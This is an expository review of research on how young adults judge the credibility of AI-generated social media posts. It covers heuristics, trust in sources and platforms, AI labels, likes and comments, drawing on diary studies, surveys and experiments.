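# How young adults judge whether AI-generated content is credible

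## What a credibility judgement is and how it is studied

Young adults, people aged 18 to 24, get much of their news from social media feeds. Those feeds mix posts made by people with posts made by generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. As they scroll, readers have to decide which posts to believe, mostly without stopping. Researchers in psychology and communication call this decision a credibility judgement. They have studied such judgements since the 1950s, first of speakers, newspapers and television and later of websites, and much of what they found also applies to AI-generated posts.

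### Believability and its three parts

Credibility is how believable a person finds a piece of content. *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (Metzger and Flanagin, 2015) treats it as a perception rather than a property of the content, so a person can find a false post highly credible or disbelieve a true one. The perception rests largely on whether the person thinks the source is honest and knows the subject.

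Credibility also differs from trust, though many studies conflate them. *Believing in Credibility Measures* (Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust, an attitude based on past experience, from credibility, a judgement about what is in front of someone at the moment. For example, a student can distrust the news in general and still believe this morning's report of a train strike.

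The classic literature divides credibility into three parts. Source credibility concerns whoever is speaking, message credibility concerns what they say and how they present it, and media credibility concerns the medium that carries it. For a TikTok video, these are the account, the video and TikTok itself. Anter and Kümpel (2026), in *Navigating Credibility on TikTok*, further divide source credibility into authority (the source's perceived competence, expertise and reputation) and identity (how familiar and socially close the source feels).

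Source, message and medium are harder to separate in practice than in theory. If a creator re-uploads a broadcaster's clip with a comment added, viewers may take the creator, the broadcaster or even the platform as the source. Researchers' questionnaires don't separate the three clearly either. Hanimann and colleagues reviewed 181 articles published between 1951 and 2018, which contained 259 credibility scales. Only 79 of the articles defined what was being measured. Most researchers distinguished source, message and medium in principle, but then asked about all three with the same words, such as "trustworthy", "accurate" and "believable". So when two studies both report a drop in credibility, one may have measured opinions of an account and the other opinions of a single post.

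### Cues and heuristics

People judge a post by a few of its features, called cues, such as an account name, a like count, a label or a spelling mistake. A heuristic is a quick rule that turns a cue into a judgement. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) gives the example of a long message. Its length is the cue, and a reader who applies the rule "length implies strength" concludes that the message is strong without weighing its content.

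A heuristic affects a judgement only if three conditions hold. For example, when someone watches a video about a medicine from an account with "Dr" in its name, they must have the title in mind when judging, the rule "experts can be trusted" must come readily to mind, and the rule must fit the question they are judging. The rule fits a claim about side effects, but it fits poorly if the question is whether the doctor in the video is a real person.

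Metzger and Flanagin describe six heuristics that earlier research found people using on websites. People trust names they recognise over names they don't (reputation), believe what others believe (endorsement), and accept a claim once a second, independent source agrees with it (consistency). They also credit whatever fits their existing views (self-confirmation), discredit the whole site if something seems off, such as a typo (expectancy violation), and are suspicious of anything that looks like selling (persuasive intent). The same cue can trigger opposite heuristics in different people. For instance, a very polished video may look professional to one viewer and like an advertisement to another.

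Metzger and Flanagin point to growing evidence that heuristics can work as well as more laborious methods, so relying on them isn't necessarily a mistake. They also discuss signalling theory, which holds that the most reliable cues are those that are hard or costly to fake. Generative AI probably does the most damage to old habits by making a professional look cheap to produce. Trusting video that looked professional worked tolerably well when making it took a crew and a budget, but the same rule may now mislead people who apply it just as they did before.

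### Quick and effortful judgement

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is the standard account of when people rely on such rules. It distinguishes systematic processing of a message, in which a person tries to understand and weigh all the available information, from heuristic processing, in which the person goes by easily noticed cues and familiar rules.

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) tested the idea on 207 undergraduates. They read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. He praised undergraduates in half the transcripts and insulted them in the other half, and he gave either two arguments or six. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, while others expected to discuss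 a different one. Students who expected to discuss his topic moved further towards his view when he gave six arguments, and it made no difference whether he had praised or insulted undergraduates. The other students moved further towards his view when he had praised undergraduates, and the number of arguments had no effect.

*A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) uses two principles to explain how much effort people put into a judgement. The first is least effort, which means that people prefer the less effortful way of judging, other things being equal. The second is sufficiency, which means that they keep going until they are as confident as they want to be. People therefore do more work when the gap between their actual and desired confidence is larger. Suppose someone wants to be 60% sure about a celebrity story, and a familiar logo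 makes them 65% sure. They stop there. If the post is about a medicine they take, they may want to be 90% sure, and the same logo leaves a gap of 25 points. They will then read more closely if they have the time and knowledge to do so.

Nearly every factor in this account makes the quick route more likely on a feed. People mostly open a feed for entertainment, so they don't need much confidence about any one post, and cues such as names and like counts give them some confidence at once. Closer reading is also hard. Anter and Kümpel note that most TikTok videos run for under a minute, and that captions open only on a click and cannot contain hyperlinks. However, they also note that a feed tailored to people's interests may show them topics they care about, which makes them want more confidence.

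People combine the two modes. In a survey of 3,991 US adults that Metzger and Flanagin describe, respondents reported both relying on gut feeling and double-checking facts. Effort also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone with a position to defend can think hard in its favour, usually while believing they are open-minded.

### Three questions about one post

Studies of AI-made content often blur three questions. Did AI make this? Did the event it shows happen? Is the claim true?

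Someone who sees a picture posted with a news story can judge whether AI made the picture, whether the event it shows happened, and whether the story is true. For example, a government and a nurses' union might agree on a pay rise by email, and someone might post the news with an AI-generated picture of the health minister shaking hands with nurses outside a hospital. The pay rise is real, but the handshake never happened. A viewer who recognises that AI made the picture and decides that the pay rise is a hoax is right about the picture's origin but wrong about the story. If the post instead used an old, genuine photograph of a handshake to illustrate an invented pay rise, the picture would not be AI-generated and the handshake would have happened, but the story would be false.

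The second question concerns perceived authenticity, the belief that the event in an image or video really took place. AI labels address only the first question. *AI Labels in Practice*, from HGI, the security research institute at Ruhr University Bochum, notes that they do not indicate whether content is factual or fictional. Viewers may still take a label as an answer to all three questions, and *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns that they may confuse the authenticity of an image with the truth of the claim beside it. The wording of a label also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) follows earlier work in distinguishing process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead.

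A study can separate any effect of an image's origin from any effect of a claim's truth by varying the two independently. The survey in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) did this with 24 simulated posts. Twelve used AI images and twelve used human-made images, and in each group six posts made a true claim and six made a false one.

### Discernment

If the aim is for people to believe true things and reject false ones, discernment is a better measure of success than average belief. Discernment is average belief in true items minus average belief in false items. For example, if participants rate posts from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and give true posts 0.70 on average and false posts 0.40, their discernment is 0.30. The table shows how different labels could change discernment.

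| Situation | True posts | False posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Label lowers belief in both by 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Label lowers belief in false posts only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Label lowers belief in true posts only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the second row, people have become more sceptical but no better at telling true posts from false ones. A researcher who showed them only false posts would have seen belief fall from 0.40 to 0.30 and might have concluded that the label worked.

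In the 24-post design, labelling every AI image puts labels on twelve posts, six true and six false. If the label lowers belief in each of these posts by the same amount and doesn't affect belief in the rest, discernment doesn't change. An AI label can raise discernment only if viewers react to it more strongly on false posts than on true ones, or if AI-made posts are more often false.

Discernment, the average rating of true posts minus the average rating of false ones, doesn't show how much someone believes overall. Someone who rates true posts 0.95 and false posts 0.65 scores 0.30, and so does someone who rates them 0.35 and 0.05, though the first person is far more inclined to believe posts of either kind. It therefore helps to have both averages as well as the difference.

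### How 18-to-24-year-olds get news

*Understanding Young News Audiences at a Time of Rapid Change* (Robertson, Ross Arguedas and colleagues, March 2026), a report from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, is the fullest recent account of this age group's news habits. It draws mainly on the institute's yearly online surveys and defines young people as those aged 18 to 24.

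In 2025, 40% of young adults who used online news in nine countries said they mainly came across it through social media. Another 26% named search engines and 7% named aggregators, which collect stories from many outlets. Only 14% mainly went directly to a news website or app, compared with 28% of people aged 55 and over. In response to a separate question in 18 markets, young adults named their main source of news of any kind, including television and print. Social media again came first, at 39%, up from 21% in 2015, while news websites and apps fell from 36% to 24%.

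This changes which cues people have to work with. Someone who types in a broadcaster's address already knows the source. People who run into news on social media are mostly there for other reasons, and Robertson and colleagues cite research showing that they are less likely to remember which outlet provided it. On social and video networks, 51% of young adults say they pay attention to individual creators who cover the news, while 39% say they pay attention to traditional outlets. Among young adults, 64% use news daily, compared with 87% of people aged 55 and over. About 15% of young adults get news from AI tools in a given week, compared with 3% of the older group.

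Young adults trust news slightly less than older people do. In 2025, 37% of young adults agreed that they could trust most news most of the time, compared with 46% of people aged 55 and over. In many countries the age groups do not differ significantly. Young adults' trust has fallen slowly over the past decade, from 41% in 2015.

These percentages describe habits and general attitudes. The trust question is about "most news", so the answers are of little use for predicting whether a respondent would believe a particular clip from a particular account. The figures also pool countries with quite different media. Robertson and colleagues compared age groups at different dates and did not follow a generation through time, so the figures cannot show whether today's young adults will keep their habits as they age. The trust figures also do not measure whether young adults are better or worse than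 their elders at spotting AI-made content.

### What each kind of study can show

Diaries and interviews come closest to everyday judgement. For seven days in December 2024, Anter and Kümpel had 46 German students aged 18 to 24 send in up to ten links a day to political or health-related TikTok videos from their own feeds. In January, each participant discussed up to four of those videos in an interview. This method records the reasons people give for believing or doubting posts they actually encountered. It also shows how cues combine, which experiments that manipulate only one or two features tend to miss.

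Those reasons are incomplete, however, because heuristics often operate without awareness. Sundar observes that people can seldom say why they accepted a message; they simply feel that it is credible. Like counts may have swayed participants even if nobody mentions them in an interview. The diary also omits videos that participants scrolled past without registering them as political. Researchers cannot use 46 volunteers to estimate what share of young adults behaves in a given way.

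Some researchers also collect records of actual use. In *Suddenly, a Whole Hour Is Gone*, a study by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, interviewees aged 16 to 24 downloaded their own TikTok data and discussed charts of it with the researchers. Such records correct faulty memories of what someone watched and for how long, but they don't show what the person believed.

Surveys show what share of people give a particular answer, and they allow comparisons between ages, countries and years. But they rely on what people say about themselves. Someone who reports checking suspicious posts may do so every day or may be remembering a single occasion. The questions are also usually about content in general.

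Researchers need an experiment to find out whether a label changes belief. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 877 people in Germany to see posts with no labels, with the label "AI-generated" or with the label "Misleading". Random assignment lets the researchers attribute differences between the groups to the labels if those differences are larger than chance would produce. Participants saw twelve Instagram-style posts, which are more realistic than the bare headlines used in many earlier experiments.

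Experiments still differ from using a real feed. In the 24-post survey, for example, participants could not like, share or comment, and the researchers told the group without labels that some images might be AI-generated. Having to rate each post also gives participants a reason to look at it that people scrolling through a feed do not have. In the heuristic-systematic model, the task raises how confident people want to be in their judgements. Experiments therefore probably overstate how many people notice a label, and perhaps how much they think about it.

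*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) points out that random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of a label's effect only for the people in the sample. Many label experiments use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer for surveys, and a label may affect them differently from other people. This may be one reason why earlier results conflict. The 2025 study used a probability sample of UK adults, who were selected at random to be invited.

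Even a good all-age sample provides little information about young adults on their own. If a tenth of 877 participants were aged 18 to 24, a study with three groups would have about 29 young adults in each. An average from 29 people is too imprecise to reveal anything but a very large effect.

Of the 181 articles that Hanimann and colleagues reviewed, 88 used student samples and 53 used other convenience samples, while only 16 drew citizens at random. The usual objection that students are unrepresentative is weaker for research on young adults, since many students are 18 to 24. But student samples leave out everyone who went from school into a job or an apprenticeship, and education may well affect how people judge what they read.

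A newer shortcut is to replace human participants with AI personas. In two bachelor theses at Delft University of Technology, a language model received profiles of invented people aged 18 to 25 and answered in their roles. Tudor (2026), in *Can AI and Media Literacy Guidance Improve AI-Generated Content Detection?*, used 20 personas, all running on the same model. Drohomirecki (2026), in *Trust in Information in the Age of Generative AI*, created 500 and analysed 124. Both students say that their results do not show how real young adults would respond, but readers can easily miss this warning when a finding is quoted second-hand, especially since one of Drohomirecki's research questions begins "How accurately can young adults distinguish".

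Research supports this warning. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews research finding that simulated participants can reproduce the direction of some experimental effects but often distort their size, and that their averages can look human while the differences between subgroups are wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes the danger as mistaking plausible language for valid evidence. Tudor's results suggest how much simulated answers can differ from human ones. His personas told AI-made texts and images from human-made ones with 85.75% accuracy before receiving any guidance, whereas research he cites found that people's detection of deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of people) was sometimes close to chance. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but a test of this kind measures what the language model can detect, whatever age the prompt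 assigns it.

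## The source: who posted it

When young adults explain why they believe a TikTok video, they mostly point to the account that posted it. Anter and Kümpel heard this from most of the 46 German students in their diary study. The study covers TikTok videos in general, not AI-generated ones specifically. It is harder to say how well judging a video by its source works now that AI can copy a newsreader's face or invent a doctor.

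### The students and their feeds

Students on a communication course recruited the participants. Anter and Kümpel asked the recruiters to avoid people they knew and look for students of other subjects, because people who study media may think about it more than most. The participants were 20.8 years old on average, and all used TikTok at least several times a week.

During the diary week, participants got a WhatsApp reminder each morning to collect political and health-related videos, and a request each evening for the links. The researchers defined both topics broadly. Political content was "everything that shapes how we live together as a society", so a video about rents would count. For the interviews, they aimed to pick two videos on each topic per person. They wanted a mix of like counts, and of accounts with and without a verification tick, which TikTok puts beside an account's name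 once it has confirmed whose account it is.

The method probably affected the results. Some participants accidentally trained TikTok to show them more political or health videos. Being interviewed about credibility also encourages people to give answers that sound sensible, and "I trust the public broadcaster" sounds more sensible than "it had a lot of likes". The interviews may therefore somewhat exaggerate how much the source matters when people are just scrolling.

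### Why the source comes first

The classic model divides credibility into source, message and medium without ranking them. Anter and Kümpel suggest that a hierarchy fits TikTok better. A trusted source is often enough on its own. Features of the message can strengthen or weaken a judgement but seldom settle it, and the platform's reputation hardly matters for a single post. The table shows how participants used the main cues on the post itself.

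| Cue | Common use | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Source authority | Often enough to believe a post | A few paid no attention to the source |
| Verification tick | A first hint | A few hardly questioned accounts that had one |
| Evidence, such as a reference to a study | Reassuring, but not decisive | Some found it sufficient, while others disregarded it |
| Tone and format | Serious, news-like videos seemed more credible | Some also found self-made videos credible |
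| Like and comment counts | A first impression | A few found them sufficient, while others ignored them on purpose |

The sources participants trusted were mostly institutions: established news outlets, public broadcasters, companies and political actors. They also trusted experts such as lawyers, doctors and fitness coaches, if these could prove their expertise, for instance with a title. Participants were sceptical of ordinary users and of what one called "random creators". Another said that information from *Tagesschau*, the main news programme on German public television, is correct "simply because it's Tagesschau". Participants didn't expect sources like this to give evidence for their claims.

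Some participants trusted well-known sources because they assumed these sources would not risk their reputation by posting fake news. The argument resembles signalling theory's point about cues that are costly to fake. A broadcaster that posts an invented story may lose an audience it spent decades building, whereas an anonymous account can delete the post and start again under another name. But the argument only works for sources that need a reputation for accuracy. Participants applied it especially to companies and political actors, where it is probably weakest. A party's supporters may not mind a misleading clip about an opponent, and a company profits if people believe its claims about its own products.

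The source also affected how much other cues mattered. Participants wanted evidence more when they doubted the account or when the topic was complicated. They did not find a video from an established news provider less credible just because it looked informal. But many were sceptical of news outlets and health experts who imitated TikTok's style too eagerly, with fast cuts, music and jokes. Perhaps viewers accept a casual style from a known source until it starts to look like pandering.

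Generative AI has weakened several of the reasons participants gave for believing a video regardless of who posted it. Some trusted interviews and street polls because they thought these were hard to fake, but AI can now generate a fake street poll. Some trusted people who showed their face because they thought such people risked personal damage if they were wrong and had probably done their research, but an AI-generated presenter faces no such risk. Participants also believed political claims they had seen in several videos, since "not everyone will have made up the same thing". This inference is reasonable if different people made the videos, but one person can use AI to make many videos repeating the same claim.

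Anter and Kümpel coded the interviews for "perceived AI generation" but report no findings under that category, so it is unclear what participants thought about content they suspected was AI-generated. They warn that people who scroll quickly and accept whatever fits their beliefs may overlook signs of AI.

### What a verification tick adds

Most participants treated the blue tick as a minor cue. One said that a tick doesn't make everything an account posts true, but that they still trust accounts with one more than accounts without. The tick influenced participants more when they already considered the account credible, and had little effect when they found the account questionable.

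A verification tick reassures viewers more about sources they already trust than about those they doubt, probably because it only confirms who runs the account. A viewer who trusts a national broadcaster only needs to know that an account in its name is genuine. If the account belongs to an unknown man who sells vitamin pills, the tick confirms his identity but gives viewers no reason to believe what he says about vitamins.

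For a few participants, the tick was enough. "I hardly question anything then," one said. Anter and Kümpel note that these participants, like those who paid no attention to the source, often used TikTok mainly for entertainment. The heuristic-systematic model predicts this for people who don't need to be very sure.

### How participants checked posts

Participants mostly relied on what they already knew and on gut feeling. One described deciding that a video was "bullshit" and scrolling on. Participants trusted their own judgment more readily with health videos, using common sense and experience to judge diets and fitness tips. They said they were more cautious with political videos and more likely to look elsewhere.

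Anter and Kümpel are especially concerned about the health videos because participants were so confident they could judge them. Personal experience is weak evidence about most health claims. Someone who gives up sugar and feels better a week later can't tell whether they would have felt better anyway.

Participants looked further only if the topic really interested them and they saw TikTok as a place to get information. Otherwise they tended not to check even videos they found questionable. Those who did check used search engines, news websites or, in a few cases, chatbots such as ChatGPT. One said they would check content "anywhere, but not on TikTok". But leaving the app takes time and effort. Another participant often used TikTok on the bus or after waking up, and didn't feel like opening a website and reading at those times.

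Comments are only one click away, and they were often the only check participants made. One participant usually forgot about a doubt if the comments didn't resolve it. Another said commenters often add detail, confirm or refute a post, and sometimes give a source. So people who distrusted TikTok as a whole could still trust the strangers who comment on it.

Participants in Anter and Kümpel's study only occasionally used the comments or checks outside TikTok, such as searching. Anter and Kümpel are inconsistent about which was more common. They put the checks outside TikTok first in their results section but emphasise the comments in their abstract and discussion, and they don't give counts that would settle it.

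Fewer participants visited the profile of the account that posted a video, which is surprising given how much they relied on the source. They seem to have judged the source mostly by what they could see while the video played, which makes a credible source easier to fake.

### Trust in news brands and creators

The German students' trust in established news outlets has some support in surveys, though the closest US figures cover ages 18 to 29. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen in the Past Year* reports that in September 2026, 60% of this group had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, 72% in information from local ones and 52% in information from social media sites. A year earlier, national news organisations and social media were almost level, at 51% and 50%, according to Pew's *Young Adults and the Future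 of News* (Forman-Katz, Lipka and colleagues, 2025). One year's rise may not last, but it suggests that young people's trust in news outlets can recover.

The rise seems to conflict with the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), in which the share of US adults of all ages who trust most news most of the time fell by five points to 25%. But the two organisations asked different questions at different times of the year. Trusting most news most of the time is a stricter standard than having "some trust" in information from national news organisations, and "news" can include whatever someone has just seen on Facebook.

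The Reuters Institute also found that trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better than trust in news as a whole. In the five countries where overall trust fell most, it fell much further than trust in any single brand. These results cover all ages, but they fit what the German students said about distrusting TikTok and trusting *Tagesschau*. If a post comes from a known outlet, a person's opinion of that outlet probably predicts whether they will believe it better than their opinion of news in general does.

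Forman-Katz and colleagues report that 38% of Americans aged 18 to 29 regularly get news from influencers. In the same age group, 80% would call someone who writes for a newspaper or news website a journalist, and 41% would say the same of someone who makes their own news videos or posts on social media. A 21-year-old man said he would probably trust an influencer he already agrees with "more than some news site". A 27-year-old woman found journalists more trustworthy if she could relate to them or their views. Both were describing source identity, or closeness, rather than source authority. The man was also using the self-confirmation heuristic, since he gave agreement as a reason for trust.

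Anter and Kümpel, however, found that who posted a video hardly mattered. They explain that their participants rarely saw videos from people they knew. Earlier research they cite found that young adults tend to believe information from their peers, so the students may trust their friends as much as anyone does but rarely see their videos on TikTok. Similarly, viewers may trust a creator they have watched for two years more than a "random creator" who turns up in their feed. People who answer survey questions about influencers are probably thinking of creators they already know.

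Young adults' trust in a source also depends on their country. People aged 18 to 24 in France consider news creators more trustworthy and more knowledgeable than mainstream media, in sharp contrast to the French population as a whole, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026). Hugo Travers, the best-known of these creators, explains the news as HugoDécrypte and reaches 28% of French people under 35. The survey had about 2,000 respondents in each country, so the French result probably comes from about 200 young adults. In Germany, respondents name few news creators, and those they do name are often journalists or presenters from traditional media.

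Worldwide, young adults who use social media for news pay more attention to creators than to traditional media, but Robertson and colleagues note that in Europe and Latin America even this age group pays more attention to traditional media. Young adults in France or the United States may therefore not share German students' trust in public broadcasters.

How people rate creators also depends on whether they watch them. Across all ages and 48 countries, respondents consider creators less trustworthy and less impartial than traditional outlets. Those who get news from creators prefer them on all eight qualities in the survey, including these two. In the UK, however, even people who get news from creators find traditional media more trustworthy and impartial, according to Egan, in *Are news creators really the new barbarians at the gate?*. The survey can't show whether watching creators makes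 people trust them or whether people watch the creators they already trust.

### When AI imitates the source

Anter and Kümpel did not study impersonation, but their participants' reasoning suggests how the source cue would fare against it.

In the simplest case, someone makes a false news clip with AI, copies the *Tagesschau* logo into the corner and posts it from an account with an unrelated name. A viewer who reads the account name can spot the fake. But on TikTok the video dominates the screen and the source information is inconspicuous at the bottom, so the logo may be easier to notice than the name. Even viewers who notice the name may not be suspicious, because ordinary users often repost broadcasters' clips.

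A more careful forger will also copy the broadcaster's account name. The tick is most useful here, since the only question is whether the account is genuine. But viewers have to notice that the tick is missing and remember that the real account has one.

Fakes of this kind make a broadcaster's logo less reliable evidence that a clip is accurate, even if the broadcaster is as accurate as ever. For example, suppose that 98% of a broadcaster's own clips are accurate, but one in five of all the clips with its logo (an invented figure) is a false one made by somebody else. A person who believes every clip with the logo will be right about 78% of the time.

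A cloned presenter, an AI-made copy of a real newsreader's face and voice, is probably harder to spot. Viewers recognise the person and may feel they know the source without looking at the account. The idea that people who show their face have something to lose also misleads them, because the damage falls on the real newsreader, not the forger. Viewers can spot the fake by checking whether the broadcaster has the same story on its own website. Participants in the German study said they were more likely to check this way for political videos than for health videos, so a cloned newsreader who recommends a diet might fool more viewers than one who announces an election result.

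The source cue is least useful when the expert is invented. Viewers can compare a video of a cloned presenter with the real person and broadcaster, but an invented doctor has no real counterpart and no reputation to lose. The German students wanted experts to prove their expertise, yet they accepted titles as proof, and anyone can type "Dr" into an account name. The students' scepticism towards unknown accounts would give them some protection, as long as the title didn't override it. To be certain, they would have to leave the app and look for the doctor on a hospital's website or in a professional register, which is the kind of effort they seldom made.

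Finally, a real account may post AI-made material. A broadcaster might illustrate a true report with an AI-generated picture, or a politician might post an AI-generated video of an opponent. The account name shows who is responsible for the post, but not how the picture or video was made. A viewer who trusts the broadcaster may therefore mistake the picture for a photograph, even though the report is true.

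Some young adults may think less of the broadcaster if it discloses its use of AI. In the 2025 survey that Robertson and colleagues analysed, 43% of people aged 18 to 24 were comfortable with news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI, and 30% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight. These answers are about comfort, and someone could dislike an AI-generated picture but still believe the report it illustrates.

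To test whether a trusted source limits the loss of belief when people know that a post is AI-made, researchers would have to vary both the source and the AI label. They could show a post from either a known broadcaster or an unknown account, each with or without the label. If the label lowered belief in the broadcaster's post from 0.80 to 0.75 and in the unknown account's post from 0.50 to 0.35, the known name would have reduced the label's effect. If belief instead fell to 0.60 for the broadcaster and only to 0.45 for the unknown account, the known name would have increased the effect, perhaps because viewers expect a broadcaster to use real pictures. An experiment with only unknown accounts could not distinguish these outcomes. Both accounts would also have to post true and false claims so that researchers could measure discernment as well as belief.

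## The platform: where it appears

Viewers who don't recognise the account behind a post can still judge the post by the app it appears on. If they think the app is full of nonsense, they doubt the post before they watch it. Most of the German students in the TikTok diary study distrusted the app in this way, but they still believed many individual videos.

### How the app sets a starting point

An example with invented figures shows how both can be true. Suppose a viewer thinks 80% of news videos on YouTube are accurate, but only 50% of those on TikTok. She sees a video from an unknown account, with a calm presenter in a studio, and thinks 60% of accurate videos and 30% of false ones look like this. Out of 100 TikTok videos, 30 accurate ones and 15 false ones would fit that description, so if she sees it on TikTok, she should be 67% sure the video is accurate. Out of 100 YouTube videos,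 48 accurate ones and 6 false ones would fit, so she should be 89% sure of the same video there.

The example shows when the platform should matter, although people don't do this arithmetic as they scroll. If the video comes from a broadcaster she trusts, she can go by the broadcaster's record, and the app makes little difference. Anter and Kümpel's participants relied heavily on known institutions, which may be why the study found the platform's reputation largely irrelevant to single posts. The platform should matter more when the account is unknown, as many are on TikTok. *In FYP We Trust* (2022) reports that much of the app's main feed, the For You page, comes from accounts that users don't follow.

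### Doubt without checking

Some of the German students who distrusted a platform checked more of what they saw there. But many thought of TikTok as a place for entertainment and light information, such as restaurant tips, where they seemed to think mistakes would do little harm. In the terms of the heuristic-systematic model, they didn't need much confidence in a TikTok video, so even their low trust was enough, and they scrolled on without checking.

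The Reuters Institute's *Snap judgements* describes similar indifference among 100 people in Brazil, India, the UK and the US, who were not all young. They trusted few news outlets and were mostly indifferent to the news they saw on Facebook, WhatsApp and Google. They didn't much care whether many of the stories were trustworthy, because they saw them as a way to pass the time. However, the researchers had chosen people with little interest in politics as well as little trust in news, and the lack of interest may explain the indifference better.

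Blanket doubt also makes accurate posts less persuasive. Some of the German students extended their scepticism about TikTok to the evidence cited in its videos, so references to real research did nothing to persuade them. Participants in the same study also found political claims more credible after seeing them in several videos, so a false claim that someone scrolled past may still make a similar one seem more credible later.

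### Which platforms young adults doubt

For *Tactics of news literacy*, Swart (2023) interviewed 36 people aged 16 to 22. According to Anter and Kümpel's summary, the participants were generally sceptical of Facebook, but many accepted what they saw on Instagram without question. The article first appeared online in May 2021, so the interviews took place before realistic AI video was common. They are useful mainly as evidence that young people can view two platforms quite differently, even when the same company owns both.

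In Anter and Kümpel's interviews from January 2025, some participants considered TikTok less credible than Instagram or YouTube because of its focus on entertainment. Participants also complained that fakes were common and that anyone could upload "complete nonsense". Anyone can upload nonsense to Instagram and YouTube too, so open uploading can't explain the difference. TikTok's reputation for entertainment probably explains more of it. But the researchers asked mainly about TikTok, and they call for systematic comparisons between platforms.

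A Polish survey of the general public found a similar pattern for TikTok and YouTube. Reporterzy.info's *Trust in social media. YouTube beats TikTok and X* reports that 32% of respondents distrusted TikTok and 13% trusted it, while 20% distrusted YouTube and 23% trusted it. Only 11% trusted Instagram, but distrust was also fairly low at 20%, and 36% were neutral. If young adults feel similarly, "rarely questioned" may describe Instagram better than "trusted".

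In the US, trust in social media as a whole varies widely with age. Forman-Katz and colleagues report that in September 2025, 50% of people aged 18 to 29 had at least some trust in information from social media sites, compared with 41% of those aged 30 to 49, 33% of those aged 50 to 64, and 24% of those aged 65 and over. These figures are higher than the 22% of people across 48 countries who trust news on social media, according to the Reuters Institute, but they cover information of all kinds and include people with only some trust.

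The same feature of a platform can also lead some young adults to trust it and others to doubt it. A 28-year-old American told Pew that he trusted X the most "because pretty much anyone can post on it", which to him meant that it wasn't biased. The German students doubted TikTok for almost the same reason.

People may also trust a platform partly because they enjoy using it. In *Factors Associated with Trust in Social Media Information*, Chung and Barry (2026) analysed survey answers from 1,258 US adults of all ages who get news on social media. Those who were more satisfied with their experience of news on Facebook, X and YouTube trusted the information there more. The survey measured satisfaction and trust at the same time, so it's also possible that people enjoy these platforms more because they trust them.

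### Snap judgements about unfamiliar sources

The 100 interviews in *Snap judgements* were the last round of a larger project. *Shortcuts to trust* (Ross Arguedas, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2023) combines them with focus groups of 70 people and interviews with another 62 from the same four countries, for a total of 232 participants. The researchers studied how people judge online news when they don't know the source. In the last round, each participant opened Facebook, Google or WhatsApp during a video call and talked through what appeared. This brought the researchers closer to everyday judgement than a general question would have. But few participants came across much news on their own, so the researchers often asked them to search for some.

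| Kind of cue | What participants looked at |
|---|---|
| Content | Figures, images, agreement within a story and between outlets, tone, layout, advertising, spelling |
| Social | Who shared the story, what commenters wrote, how many likes, views or followers it had |
| Platform | Position in the ranking, labels such as verification ticks |

Participants in the four countries mentioned much the same cues. The cues varied more by platform, because people can only use what a platform displays. The cues were the order of results on Google, likes and comments on Facebook, and the sender's name on WhatsApp.

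The study is a good guide to the range of cues, but it can't show how strongly any of them affects belief. It also doesn't cover TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, and the last interviews took place in January 2022. Several participants treated watching a video as equivalent to seeing the event themselves, which was a safer assumption then than it is now. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, funded the research.

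### Likes, views and shares

Likes and views affect credibility judgments through the endorsement heuristic. An Indian participant distrusted a Facebook post because only 19 people had liked the page. A Brazilian thought that more views made a story more trustworthy. Some German students ignored the numbers on purpose. One of them had seen too many videos "with tons of likes that tell complete nonsense".

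Research is mixed on how much likes, comments and shares affect credibility. Anter and Kümpel cite some studies in which they raised credibility, one that found them largely irrelevant, and one in which they helped mainly when the source already had authority. Ross Arguedas and colleagues cite evidence that people who know less about news consider such counts more reliable. That could explain part of the disagreement, since a sample of keen news readers would show a weaker effect.

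A like count is weak evidence that a video is accurate, even if every like is real. People like a video because it's funny or they agree with it, and few have checked it. The count also depends on how many people the platform showed the video to. If a feed favours videos with many early likes, those videos reach more people and collect more likes, so a small early lead can become a huge one. A viewer who sees 200,000 likes may think 200,000 people reached the same judgement independently, when most of them saw the video only because others had liked it.

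Fake engagement makes likes and comments a less reliable cue. Anyone can buy likes or run a network of automated accounts, and AI can now write varied comments for those accounts to post. Signalling theory would predict that a cue this easy to fake loses much of its value. But viewers can't see which likes are fake, so those who rely on the cue have no obvious point at which to stop.

When people can see who shared a post, they may judge it by how much they trust that person. Vidya, an Indian WhatsApp user, said she might not even check news from someone she trusted. Antonia, in Brazil, trusted everything from her university groups but not her family group, whose members "will share just anything". Ross Arguedas and colleagues warn that people may wrongly assume a friend vetted an article before sharing it. TikTok's main feed mostly lacks this cue because the app has no public sharing feature.

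When people know only that a message has been shared widely, they disagree about whether to trust it. WhatsApp marks some messages as "forwarded many times". One Indian participant took this label as a sign of advertising or propaganda and trusted such messages less. Another participant, Vidya, trusted them more because "people must have seen something good in those messages".

### The top comments

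Participants in the four-country study used comments more often to decide what not to believe than what to believe. This fits earlier findings that negative comments lower a message's credibility. One Indian participant looked for comments from people who said they had visited a website and found it fake. She and others thought strangers were less likely than news organisations to have a hidden agenda.

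Comments can quickly warn viewers that a video is AI-made. If one viewer notices that a politician's hand has six fingers and says so, thousands of others can learn from it. Anter and Kümpel point out that TikTok moves popular comments to the top, and suggest that these are probably the ones users find helpful.

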